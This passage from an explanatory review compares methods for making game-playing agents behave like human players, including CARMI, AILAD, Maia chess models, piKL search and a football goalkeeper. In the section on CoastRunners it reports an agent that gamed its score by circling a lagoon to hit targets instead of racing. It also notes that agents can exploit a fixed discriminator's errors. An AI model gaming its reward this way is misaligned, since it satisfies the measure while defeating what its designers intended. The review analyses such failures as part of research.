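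The researchers trained CARMI on five metrics, including shots and heals per turn. They had 175 sets of metrics, from 25 people on seven levels, and kept two more levels for testing. They also sorted the human data into three clusters and drew CARMI's test targets from each cluster in turn. On the training levels, CARMI fired 1.7 shots per turn and won 68% of its games, while people fired 1.9 and won 88%. On the test levels, CARMI won 74% of its games and people won 95%.

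When CARMI imitated the players in each cluster, its win rate also changed in the same direction as theirs. Both win rates rose on the test levels for the first two clusters and fell for the third. The researchers present this as useful feedback for designers, but the evidence is weak. The third cluster's win rate on the test levels was 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 25 points, so its drop from 87% could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would also get all three directions right one time in eight.

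When the researchers compared all five metrics jointly, CARMI's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the players was 0.60 on the training levels, compared with 0.73 for CARI. On the test levels, the figures were 0.78 and 0.80. CARMI's advantage almost disappeared on new levels, although 50 human data points are too few to estimate a five-dimensional distribution well.

### A learned comparison with human metrics

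CARMI's reward gives every metric the same importance. AILAD, the later method that Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues developed, learns how to compare the metrics instead. A neural network called a discriminator receives the metrics from one episode and estimates the probability D that they came from a person. The agent's reward for the episode is

r = log D − log(1 − D),

which is positive when the discriminator considers a human source more likely than not. The two networks train together, as in the generative adversarial networks that produce realistic images. If the agent matches people on everything except heals, the discriminator can concentrate on heals, and the agent keeps losing reward until it corrects them.

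We can calculate this reward for level A, again with coins as the only metric. If a result has probability p among people and q among the agent's runs, the best possible discriminator gives D = p/(p + q), so the reward is ln(p/q). An agent that takes each route half the time receives ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.34 for a run with 2 coins and ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ −0.51 for a run with 8, which encourages it to take the safe route more often. Once it takes the safe route 70% of the time, the fitted reward is zero for both results and is therefore consistent with any motive.

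AILAD's network still contains some information after a perfect match. The method estimates q from the agent's own episodes and learns a separate function f, so that the reward is f − log q. With perfect training, f equals log p. On level A, f is higher for the safe route's result by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847, which is the value β(0.3 − 6w) must have in the three explanations of the 70% share. The discriminator therefore recovers the information about the reward in the human statistics, but it can't separate β from w any better than we could.

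AILAD's agent also receives a list of random numbers, called a latent input, at the start of each episode. The agent can learn to play in different styles for different numbers, so that it is aggressive throughout one episode and cautious throughout another. Unlike CARMI's targets, these numbers have no fixed meaning, so a designer can't use them to request a particular style. The reward doesn't depend on the numbers, so the agent could also learn to ignore them.

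The researchers trained AILAD and a new version of CARMI on seven metrics, including the shots and stabs the heroes received. The 25 players provided 200 sets of metrics from eight training levels, and a ninth level served as the test. The average divergence from the players on the training levels was 0.25 for AILAD and 0.33 for CARMI. On the test level, it was 0.52 for AILAD and 0.59 for CARMI. The difference on the training levels came largely from shots, where the divergence was 0.28 for AILAD and 0.52 for CARMI. On stabs, it was 0.32 for both.

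These figures average over seven separate comparisons, so they don't show whether an agent combines shots and heals as people do. The rise on the test level is also hard to interpret because the human distribution there comes from only 25 sets of metrics. Even a perfect imitation would probably have a higher divergence there than on the training levels. Comparing one half of the players with the other would show how much of the rise is due to the small sample.

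The researchers also removed parts of AILAD to see what each contributed. Without the latent input, the divergence on the training levels was 0.30 instead of 0.25. When they trained the discriminator in advance and then never updated it, the divergence was 0.43, worse than CARMI's. An agent can learn to exploit a fixed discriminator's errors without becoming more human-like.

### Similar metrics in a different game

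The researchers recorded several metrics that neither agent had trained on. Shots are the only trained metric in this table:

| Metric | Players, training levels | AILAD | CARMI | Players, test level | AILAD | CARMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Distance between heroes | 4.7 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Health lost by heroes | 31% | 55% | 72% | 39% | 70% | 73% |
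| Health lost by enemies | 98% | 91% | 75% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
| Turns per game | 6.5 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Games won | 89% | 66% | 20% | 91% | 56% | 7% |

AILAD played more like people than CARMI did in every comparison. On the training levels, it also kept its heroes about as close together as people did, although it received no reward for doing so. But its heroes lost far more health than people's did, and it won 66% of its games, while people won 89%. A designer who relied on AILAD's results would conclude that the levels are much harder than they are.

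The trained metrics allow this because they count actions without recording their circumstances. Two players can fire the same number of shots, one at an enemy about to attack and the other at an enemy that poses no threat. AILAD and the players even received the same average number of shots (0.3) and stabs (0.2), but these averages are rounded to one decimal place, which could hide a real difference.

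Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest adding more defensive metrics. This might well make the agent win more often, since each new metric rules out some ways of playing that people don't use. They could also add the win rate, but a matching win rate would no longer be independent evidence that the agent plays like a person. They acknowledge that few guarantees are possible about the agent's overall behaviour, and argue that the metrics sometimes matter more than the behaviour that produces them, as in automated playtests.

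CARMI's 20% win rate is puzzling because its paper reported 68% in what is essentially the same game. The two versions trained on different metrics, but how the researchers chose the targets may matter more. In the earlier test, they drew targets from clusters of real players, which preserved some of the relationships between metrics. In the comparison with AILAD, they drew each target independently. CARMI may therefore have received combinations that no player would produce, such as very few attacks but heavy use of the ability that strengthens attacks. The 20% win rate with independent targets probably understates how well CARMI can perform.

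### Targets chosen without human data

Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *Learning Controllable and Diverse Player Behaviors in Multi-Agent Environments*, also give their agent targets, but they don't take these from players. Their method, Uniform Behavior Conditioned Learning (UBCL), describes play by a list b of six numbers between 0 and 1. Each episode has a random target b*, and the reward at each step is

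rₜ = λ(‖bₜ₋₁ − b*‖ − ‖bₜ − b*‖) / ‖b*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and λ = 10. The list b starts at zero, so without discounting the rewards add up to

λ(1 − ‖b_T − b*‖ / ‖b*‖).

The total is 10 if the agent finishes exactly on target. Dividing by ‖b*‖ makes this maximum the same for every target. Otherwise, the agent could earn more from extreme targets and would have less reason to learn moderate ones.

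If the agent can reach any target, it should be able to reach those that describe real players. A studio could calculate the six numbers from a person's recent games and give them to the agent without retraining it, for instance so that it can replace a player who has lost their connection. Some random targets are impossible, but the agent can still learn from them because it earns reward for moving towards them.

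Cilan and Özgövde tested the method in a game they built for two teams of two, in which players score by collecting coins, taking diamonds from dangerous areas or killing opponents. They trained the agent for nearly 200 million steps, equivalent to about 5,500 hours of play. Its accuracy varied between the six dimensions:

| Dimension | Definition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, diamond and kill shares | Share of the player's score from each source | Among the most accurate, with low variance |
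| Dominance | Total score divided by a theoretical limit | Among the most accurate, with low variance |
| Distance from teammate | Average distance divided by the largest possible | Higher errors |
| Mobility | Share of the map's cells visited | A large average error in one direction |

An agent only partly controls its distance from its teammate, because the teammate has its own target and may move away. Cilan and Özgövde also attribute problems with cooperation and long-term strategy to the reward's short horizon. Because later rewards are discounted, the agent does better by approaching its target early than by planning for the end of the game. Their discount factor is 0.99 and there are about ten steps per second, so a reward one minute away counts only about 0.2% as much as an immediate one.

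A version of CARI was trained in the same game for comparison. Over 1,000 games, its behaviour was mostly near the edges of the range, as we would expect from an agent that maximises weighted sums. UBCL also covered the middle, where many human players probably are.

These results show how well the researchers can control UBCL's agent. They don't test whether it plays like a person, because the researchers chose all the targets themselves and have not yet run a study with human players. Even an agent that hits every target could differ from a person in ways the six numbers don't measure, as AILAD's agent did. The researchers also recommend averaging a player's numbers over several games, which would blend any different styles she uses.

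### Human strategies in AlphaStar's training

DeepMind had already used human statistics in a reward in 2019, for a different purpose. Its program AlphaStar plays *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army over thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why an agent struggles to find new strategies by chance. An agent that has learned to win with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so it has no reason to keep trying them.

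The researchers first trained a network to predict people's actions in a public collection of anonymised replays. This network alone was rated above 84% of ranked players, so it did not play like an average player. They then trained agents to win, starting from this network. Some of these agents received a statistic, also written z, that summarised the strategy from a human game. One example is the build order, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. These agents earned an additional reward, often called a pseudo-reward, for following that strategy. Other agents chose their own strategies. All of the agents received a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from those of the original network.

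The researchers measured what each use of human data contributed in simplified experiments on one map. They used Elo ratings, in which a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" bot scores 418:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

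The last step added 140 rating points, enough to win about 69% of games against the version without it. The penalty made a larger difference of 380 points. These ratings measure strength, so they show that human strategies helped the agent explore, but not whether it played like a person. For the final matches against people, the researchers used agents without a target strategy, which were rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

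### What is left to validate

Fitting a reward to human metrics doesn't test whether it captures players' motives. Under CARMI's reward, every human game earns the maximum reward for some target, because we can always set the target to the metrics the player ended with. We can therefore use the reward to describe any player, but not to determine whether she wanted to win.

We can still test the behaviour claim on metrics that the fitting didn't use, such as AILAD's win rate, and on new levels. New levels are a demanding test for CARMI because, until people have played a level, we don't know its μₗ or σₗ and so can't calculate the agent's distance from its target. Any prediction for a new level therefore depends on how the trained policy generalises to that level.

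Suppose we train CARMI on level A, and it learns to take the safe route whenever its target is less than 0.44 standard deviations above the average. If it applies the same rule on level B, it will again take the safe route 67% of the time, but players with w = 0.04 would take it 96% of the time. We could match them by retraining the agent on data from level B, but that requires already knowing what people do there.

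An agent's predictions for a new level should also be compared with a simple rule, that people will do what they did on earlier levels. In the AILAD experiment, players won 89% of games on the training levels, so this rule would predict 89% on the test level. Players actually won 91% there, while AILAD won 56%. The rule also does slightly better on the seven trained metrics, where the errors in the averages add up to 0.8 for the rule and 0.9 for both AILAD and CARMI.

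CARMI's original experiment gives a more favourable result. The errors in its five trained metrics add up to 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the simple rule. Its win rate of 74% was too low, but the change in its win rate was more accurate. CARMI won 6 percentage points more often on the test levels than on the training levels, and adding this to the players' 88% on the training levels gives 94%, close to their true 95% on the test levels. The same correction fails for AILAD, whose win rate fell by 10 points while the players' rose by 2. With only one or two test levels in each experiment, we can't say which result is more typical.

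In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) run a much larger test with language models. They fit prompts to human data from some games and test the prompts on others. They don't fit a reward function, but they also have to distinguish a general explanation from a description of one dataset.

They illustrate this with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. Suppose people with $20 offer between $6 and $9. A language model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match them, even if we fit the prompt to half the people and test it on the other half. The prompt fails only when the sum changes to $5. A prompt such as "You are self-interested but fair" has a better chance of working in both games. Similarly, holding out some of the players on a level is a weak test of a fitted reward, because the other players already provide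 that level's statistics.

In their main experiment, Manning and Horton wrote prompts based on a theory of how many steps ahead people reason about their opponents. They fitted a mixture of these prompts to fewer than 200 human choices in a game where players request between 11 and 20 shekels and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. They checked the mixture on variants of this game before using it on new games. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched people in one variant but failed in others.

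The researchers then defined a population of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the language model gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability with the fitted prompts as without them. With the prompts, it also did better than two standard theories of strategic behaviour. With only about three people per game, the experiment provides little information about any particular game, but the random draw allows conclusions about the whole population of games. A studio with a level generator could similarly test a fitted reward by fitting it on existing levels and asking a few people to play each of several hundred new ones drawn at random.

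## High scores and human-like play

Researchers train most game-playing agents to score points or win, with no human statistics in the reward. If people also play to win, such an agent might play like them. But the easiest way to earn the reward may be one that people don't use, and people make mistakes that the agent doesn't.

### A high score without finishing the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* with the game score as its reward. Most players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went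 the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

The share of races finished would have exposed the problem. OpenAI doesn't report this figure for people but expects that the vast majority would try to complete the course. If people finish nine races in ten, an agent that plays like them has a one in ten billion chance of finishing none of its first ten races, so a few recordings would have been enough to show the difference. The agent's average score was also higher than the human average, but researchers usually count that as a success.

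Players' choices also fit this reward badly, since anyone who sails past the lagoon gives up points. However, a player who wants only points might sail past because she doesn't know that circling the lagoon earns more. A studio could tell players this and see whether they start circling.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to a shaping mistake, in which bonuses meant to guide the boat along the track changed the best policy. Without discounting, potential-based bonuses would have cancelled out over each circle, but the points for targets have no matching deduction, so the boat gains points on every lap of the lagoon.

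### Weakened engines and human players

In chess, nobody can collect points without trying to win, so a reward for winning should be closer to what players want. While developing Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this indirectly by measuring how often various programs chose the move a person had played.

One program was Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches through possible continuations. Chess sites weaken it for ordinary players by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. Another was Leela, which is weaker if we take a version from early in its self-play training. Maia has a similar neural network to Leela's but learned from human games. The table gives the rating group that each version predicted best:

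| Program | Rating group it predicted best | Accuracy in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

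Every version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, including the versions weak enough for beginners to beat. Of these versions, the strongest was usually the best at predicting weak players' moves, even though it plays far better than they do. One of the stronger versions of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

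A likely reason is that people and weakened engines make different mistakes. An engine with a depth limit misses whatever lies beyond that depth, while a person may follow one familiar line much further and still overlook a simple capture. Maia predicted even people's serious mistakes better than Leela did in almost every comparison.

Like any mismatch, these results count against the reward for winning only when combined with a model of how people make mistakes, such as a shallow search. The comparison between Maia and Leela also changes two things at once, because Leela searches before it moves and Maia doesn't. When the researchers gave Maia a small amount of search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

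A weakened engine can win as often as a person without playing like one. An agent reaches human level if it does at least as well as people, but an agent meant to reproduce human behaviour is wrong if it does better. Suppose people need between 25 and 90 moves to finish a puzzle, with a median of 40, and a benchmark gives full marks to any agent that needs 40 or fewer. An agent that always needs 12 moves and one that always needs exactly 40 both get full marks, but no group of people plays like either.

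Zhao and colleagues at Electronic Arts used action counts to check whether the careers in *The Sims Mobile* take similar amounts of effort. Their planning program looked for a short sequence of actions that completes each career. It produced the same sequence every time, so it could help designers compare careers but couldn't show how much players would vary.

In another mobile game, Zhao and colleagues wanted to measure how a competent player would progress. Their agent received a reward of 1 for reaching an early goal, −1 for an invalid action and −0.1 for doing nothing. In some episodes it kept repeating an invalid action because the game hardly changed after each attempt. A person would probably have tried something else. The failure led the team to ask whether people could tell which actions were available. After collecting more feedback from people, the designers decided that the game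 needed clearer visual cues.

### Newer models of human chess players

Since 2020, researchers have improved predictions of human chess moves without adding a reward. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the nine separate models with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Its tests cover accuracy, games between players of different strengths, and how coherent the predictions are across ratings. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses this design to study how the network imitates weaker players. It changes only the ratings, keeping the position and network fixed, so any difference in the predicted move comes from the ratings.

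*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, which learns from the full sequence of moves in a game. It also models how long people think and when they resign, both of which affect whether an opponent seems human. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on their Chessformer design, was the most accurate of the models they compared on 884,049 positions from Lichess:

| Model | Share of human moves predicted | Uses earlier moves |
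|---|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | Yes |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | Yes |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | Yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes |

Part of the improvement comes from giving the models more information. GPT-3.5, a language model not designed to play chess, did better than the two models that saw only the current position. Monroe and colleagues also found that Maia-3's design predicted moves substantially better when it received the previous seven positions. Earlier moves help to predict a person's next move because people make plans and stick to them, even though choosing the best move requires only the current position and a few details about castling and repetition.

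The size of an improvement also depends on the test positions. *Otter* puts Maia-2's advantage over Maia at nearly two percentage points, compared with 0.4 in the table. It also reports state-of-the-art accuracy for its own model, which uses the last 20 moves and the clock. That model has 15.3 million parameters, compared with 79 million for Maia-3, but a fair comparison of their accuracy would require testing both on the same positions.

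Monroe and colleagues also trained a network with the Chessformer design on games Leela had played against itself. The network raised Leela's rating by over 100 points, and versions of Leela with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that strength and compatibility with people need not be opposing goals. This seems right for the design. But they trained separate networks for the two goals, one on human games and one on Leela's games, so the result doesn't show that a single policy can be both as strong as Leela and as human-like as Maia-3.

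Prediction accuracy can rank an agent that maximises completion above one that plays exactly like people. On level A, players take the safe route 70% of the time, so the safe route is the best prediction for any single run. An agent that maximises completion always takes that route and is right 70% of the time. A perfect model of the players that chooses routes at random with the human probabilities matches a given run only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

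An investigator can avoid this by scoring each model on the probability it gave to what people did. The maximising agent gives the risky route a probability of zero, so a single player who takes that route rules the agent out.

### Search with a penalty for unlikely moves

Instead of choosing between a reward and a copy of human play, researchers can combine them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, with a family of methods known as piKL. They begin with a network that imitates people and gives each action a probability π_H(a). They then look for a policy π that maximises

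Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_H(a)).

The first sum is the average action value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as π favours actions that people rarely choose. The weight λ sets how much value the agent will give up to stay close to human play. For a single decision with known action values, the solution is

π(a) ∝ π_H(a) e^(Q(a)/λ).

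The agent takes the best action when λ is close to zero and copies people when λ is very large. If the human network gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes logit choice with β = 1/λ. The method generalises logit choice by starting from human habits instead of a random choice.

On level A, suppose the human network gives the safe route its true probability of 70%, and the reward is 1 for finishing:

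| λ | Safe share | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.89 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.90 |

Here, a smaller λ makes the agent stronger but less human, because the copy was already perfect. If the copy is imperfect, the reward can improve predictions. For example, if the network had learned a safe share of only 60%, a λ of about 0.68 would bring the agent to the correct 70%. In chess, a network without search may miss a tactic that a good player would calculate, and a little search can correct that mistake.

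In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that search with this penalty played better than the imitation network alone and predicted human moves more accurately. They also tested a related method in Diplomacy, a board game in which players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. In a version without negotiation, the method predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and played much better.

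Monroe and colleagues describe the gain in predicting chess moves as slight. Allie's search also added only 0.2 percentage points to its accuracy, and Maia-3 then beat Allie by 1.2 points without search. So far, better imitation has improved chess predictions more than search has. *Matilda* (2026) uses Maia-3's predictions to guide a search. For Go, it uses a network that KataGo's developer trained to imitate players of different strengths and eras.

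An investigator could use the same formula to test a candidate reward. If the reward adds information about people's choices, some value of λ should give better predictions on new games than the human network alone. If the best λ is so large that the agent just copies people, the reward adds no information. An improvement could also come from the reward correcting a weak human network rather than capturing what people want, so the test should use the best human network available.

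### Rewards for aims besides winning

People may also care about things other than winning. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30 experienced players of *Honor of Kings*, a game for two teams of five. Half were in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. Each could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight or suggest others. A high MVP score, which rates a player's own contribution, received more votes than winning the match. The other goals in the top five were taking part in more of the action, having more highlights and collecting more resources.

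The researchers used these votes to train agents as teammates. They started with an agent that had learned to win, and added a reward for how well its human partner achieved the four goals besides winning. The agent also earned this reward when the partner succeeded without help, so it followed its partner around for the whole game, and the team won much less often.

Gao and colleagues therefore rewarded only the agent's own contribution. They first estimated V_H(s), the total that a partner would achieve from state s alongside the original agent. The gain from an action a was then

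Δ(s, a) = E[G_H | s, a] − V_H(s),

where G_H is the partner's later total on the four goals. The new agent learned only from actions with a positive gain. During training, its partner was a network that imitates people. The 30 players then each played 20 matches alongside four copies of either the original agent or the new one:

| Partner's result | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, new agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, new agent |
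|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |

The players preferred the new agent and said it gave them a better experience, although they won less often with it. If each person played half of their matches with each agent, the overall fall in the win rate is only about 1.2 standard errors. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so the fall is probably real.

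This is better evidence about motives than matching win rates would be, because players said what they wanted and then preferred an agent that gave them more of it. But it doesn't show what reward would reproduce their play. The votes show how many people care about each goal, not how much of their chance of winning they would give up for it. Gao and colleagues also rewarded the agent for helping its partner rather than for playing like a person. To test whether these goals reproduce human play, they would need to train an agent to pursue them for itself and compare its statistics with those of human players.

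Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, took their reward from a professional's advice. They asked a goalkeeper how a real keeper would act in various training situations, and used the answers to train the goalkeeper in Electronic Arts' *EA SPORTS FC 25*. The reward has three parts:

- a reward for catching or deflecting the ball
- a reward for staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal
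- penalties for jerky movement

The second and third parts partly make up for the fact that the agent never gets tired. It can stop more shots by moving constantly, while human goalkeepers have to save energy. Early versions of the agent easily beat the game's existing goalkeeper program, but the way they moved made them less believable and less fun to play against. The researchers decided that smooth movement was more important than stopping every possible shot.

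In an automatic test with 2,000 shots, the trained goalkeeper succeeded 73% of the time and the existing program 66%. Against one experienced human player, the trained goalkeeper saved 54% of shots and the existing program 48%. Even if the player faced each goalkeeper 400 times, that difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors. The studio has since adopted the method in the latest game in the series.

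The evidence that the goalkeeper is human-like comes from comments by testers and professionals. The human player called its movement "much more realistic", and a professional praised how it moved forward as a striker approached. Sestini and colleagues did not compare its play with statistics from human goalkeepers, and they acknowledge that it still moves less smoothly than the existing program. They could compare how far the agent and real goalkeepers stand from the line between the ball and the goal, and how often each changes direction. The data on human goalkeepers would have to come from real matches, because the agent is supposed to resemble professional goalkeepers rather than people playing the video game.

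### What viewers notice

In *Cautious Curiosity*, Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023) asked a larger group of people to judge how human an agent looked. Their agent played the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with a reward from the game and an intrinsic reward for curiosity. Most curiosity rewards grow with P, the error in the agent's prediction of what will happen next. Zhou and colleagues instead based theirs on psychological research suggesting that people lose interest in things that are too unfamiliar. With a scaling factor of 1, their intrinsic reward is P up to a threshold ψ and 2ψ − P above it, so it peaks at ψ.

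The threshold rises as the agent sees more of the level. Once it exceeds the largest prediction errors, the reward is the same as an ordinary curiosity reward, so the agent is cautious mainly at the start.

The researchers compared this agent with three average human players, an agent with ordinary curiosity, one without curiosity and one that acted at random. They paid 100 people to watch three one-minute videos of each type of player and rate them from 0 (not human) to 10 (human). The viewers also explained their ratings, and 474 of the 1,500 explanations were specific enough to use. From the published counts, we can calculate how many of these gave a reason for thinking that the player was human:

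| Player | Median ratings of the three videos | Explanations for "human" | Average mistakes | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7, 7, 7 | 45% | 3.67 | 96 |
| Cautious curiosity | 7, 7, 7 | 42% | 4 | 65 |
| Ordinary curiosity | 5, 6, 4.5 | 32% | 1 | 58.3 |
| No curiosity | 5, 6, 7 | 21% | 1.33 | 60 |
| Random | 3, 4, 3 | 6% | – | Never finished |

The cautious agent received the same median ratings as people, and its ratings overall did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.16). However, its ratings also did not differ significantly from those of the agent without curiosity (p = 0.16), so the ratings alone are weak evidence that cautious curiosity made the agent seem more human. Viewers' explanations differed more clearly between the two agents, but each viewer could give several, so the explanations aren't independent.

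The viewers were also unsure whether the real players were human. More than half of the usable explanations for the human videos gave reasons to think a computer was playing, such as fast reactions or perfect skill. If an agent looks as human as a real player to these viewers, that is fairly weak evidence that it plays like a person.

The cautious agent only partly resembled people on these statistics. It made about as many mistakes as people did, and mistakes were the most common reason viewers gave for thinking a player was human. But it finished the level in about two-thirds of the time people took, which was much closer to the other trained agents' times. Viewers also noticed behaviour that neither statistic measures, such as jumping pointlessly at the start of the level and ignoring coins and mushrooms. A studio could turn these observations into new statistics, such as the number of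 coins collected, and check them on many more than three players.

The agent may also have made more mistakes because it had learned less. Zhou and colleagues trained each agent for 50 episodes and found that the cautious reward lowered performance. If a weaker agent without curiosity made four mistakes per level, viewers might find it equally human. The researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing agents with different rewards but equal skill.

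### Copying players without a reward

To reproduce human play, a studio can train a network to copy recorded players without using a reward. For chess players rated between 1100 and 1900, every version of Maia predicted moves better than every version of Stockfish and Leela. OpenAI also suggests learning from human demonstrations to solve the problem in *CoastRunners*, since most people would try to finish the race.

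Zhao and colleagues chose imitation learning for a shooting game in which designers wanted agents with different styles, such as a sniper who waits for enemies and a sneaky player who avoids combat. They thought a reward for a style would be hard to write, and training an agent on such a reward could have taken thousands of episodes. With imitation learning, a designer can demonstrate the style instead.

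A good reason to prefer a reward function over a model that imitates human play would be that it predicts what people will do after the game changes, before there is any new play to imitate. The imitating model's mistakes can also compound when it plays on its own, but this is a weaker reason because more data or further training can reduce them.

Suppose an update to level A takes away the coins of players who fail. The safe route is now worth 0.9 + 1.8w and the risky one 0.6 + 4.8w, so the difference between them changes from 0.3 − 6w to 0.3 − 3w. A copy of the old players knows nothing about the new rule:

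| Model | Safe share before the update | Safe share after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the players | 70% | 70% |
| Reward with w = 0, β = 2.82 | 70% | 70% |
| Reward with w = 0.02, β = 4.71 | 70% | 76% |
| Reward with w = 0.04, β = 14.1 | 70% | 93% |

If 76% of people take the safe route after the update, the reward with w = 0.02 will have correctly predicted the share, which the copy could not do. If the share stays at 70%, the copy does as well as the reward for finishing alone, and better than the other two.

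There is little evidence that rewards have this advantage in practice. Most chess positions after the opening are new, and Maia and its successors still predict moves in them. Imitation can therefore work in new situations as long as the rules stay the same. AILAD's fitted reward, by contrast, predicted the win rate on a new level less accurately than the assumption that the rate would not change.

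The cautious agent in *Super Mario Bros.* also died near the start of the next three levels. This result is evidence about the policy it learned on the first level, not about the reward. A fair test of the reward would be to train a new agent on each level with the same reward and compare its play with human play on that level.

In the goalkeeper study, experts found situations in which the agent did badly after its main training, including two where it succeeded only 28% and 14% of the time. The researchers then trained it on each of these situations in turn, and its success rates rose to 78% and 60%. The earlier failures therefore came at least partly from a lack of practice, not from the reward. But the higher success rates don't show whether the agent had become more like a human goalkeeper.

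Roohi and colleagues' work on *Angry Birds Dream Blast* gives some evidence for rewards, because agents trained with one reward helped predict human pass rates on levels left out of the fit. However, the predictions also relied on human data from other levels, and the researchers did not compare them with predictions from a network that copies players.

A studio can also use a copy and a reward together after an update. Under logit choice, the new odds of taking the safe route are the old odds multiplied by e^(βΔ), where Δ is how much the update changes the safe route's value relative to the other route's. The copy supplies the old odds, including any habits the reward leaves out, so the reward only has to describe how the update changes each route's value. With w = 0.02, Δ is 0.06, and the safe share rises from 70% to 76%, as in the table.

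Chess variants would allow a much larger test. Lichess also hosts antichess, in which players must capture if they can and win by losing all their pieces. A model trained to imitate ordinary chess players would protect its queen, while an agent rewarded for winning antichess would learn to give it away. An investigator could compare how well the imitation model, the rewarded agent and a combination of the two predict the moves people make in their first few games of antichess. Once people had played enough games, a new network trained on those games would probably predict their moves best, so a reward should have its greatest advantage soon after the rules change.
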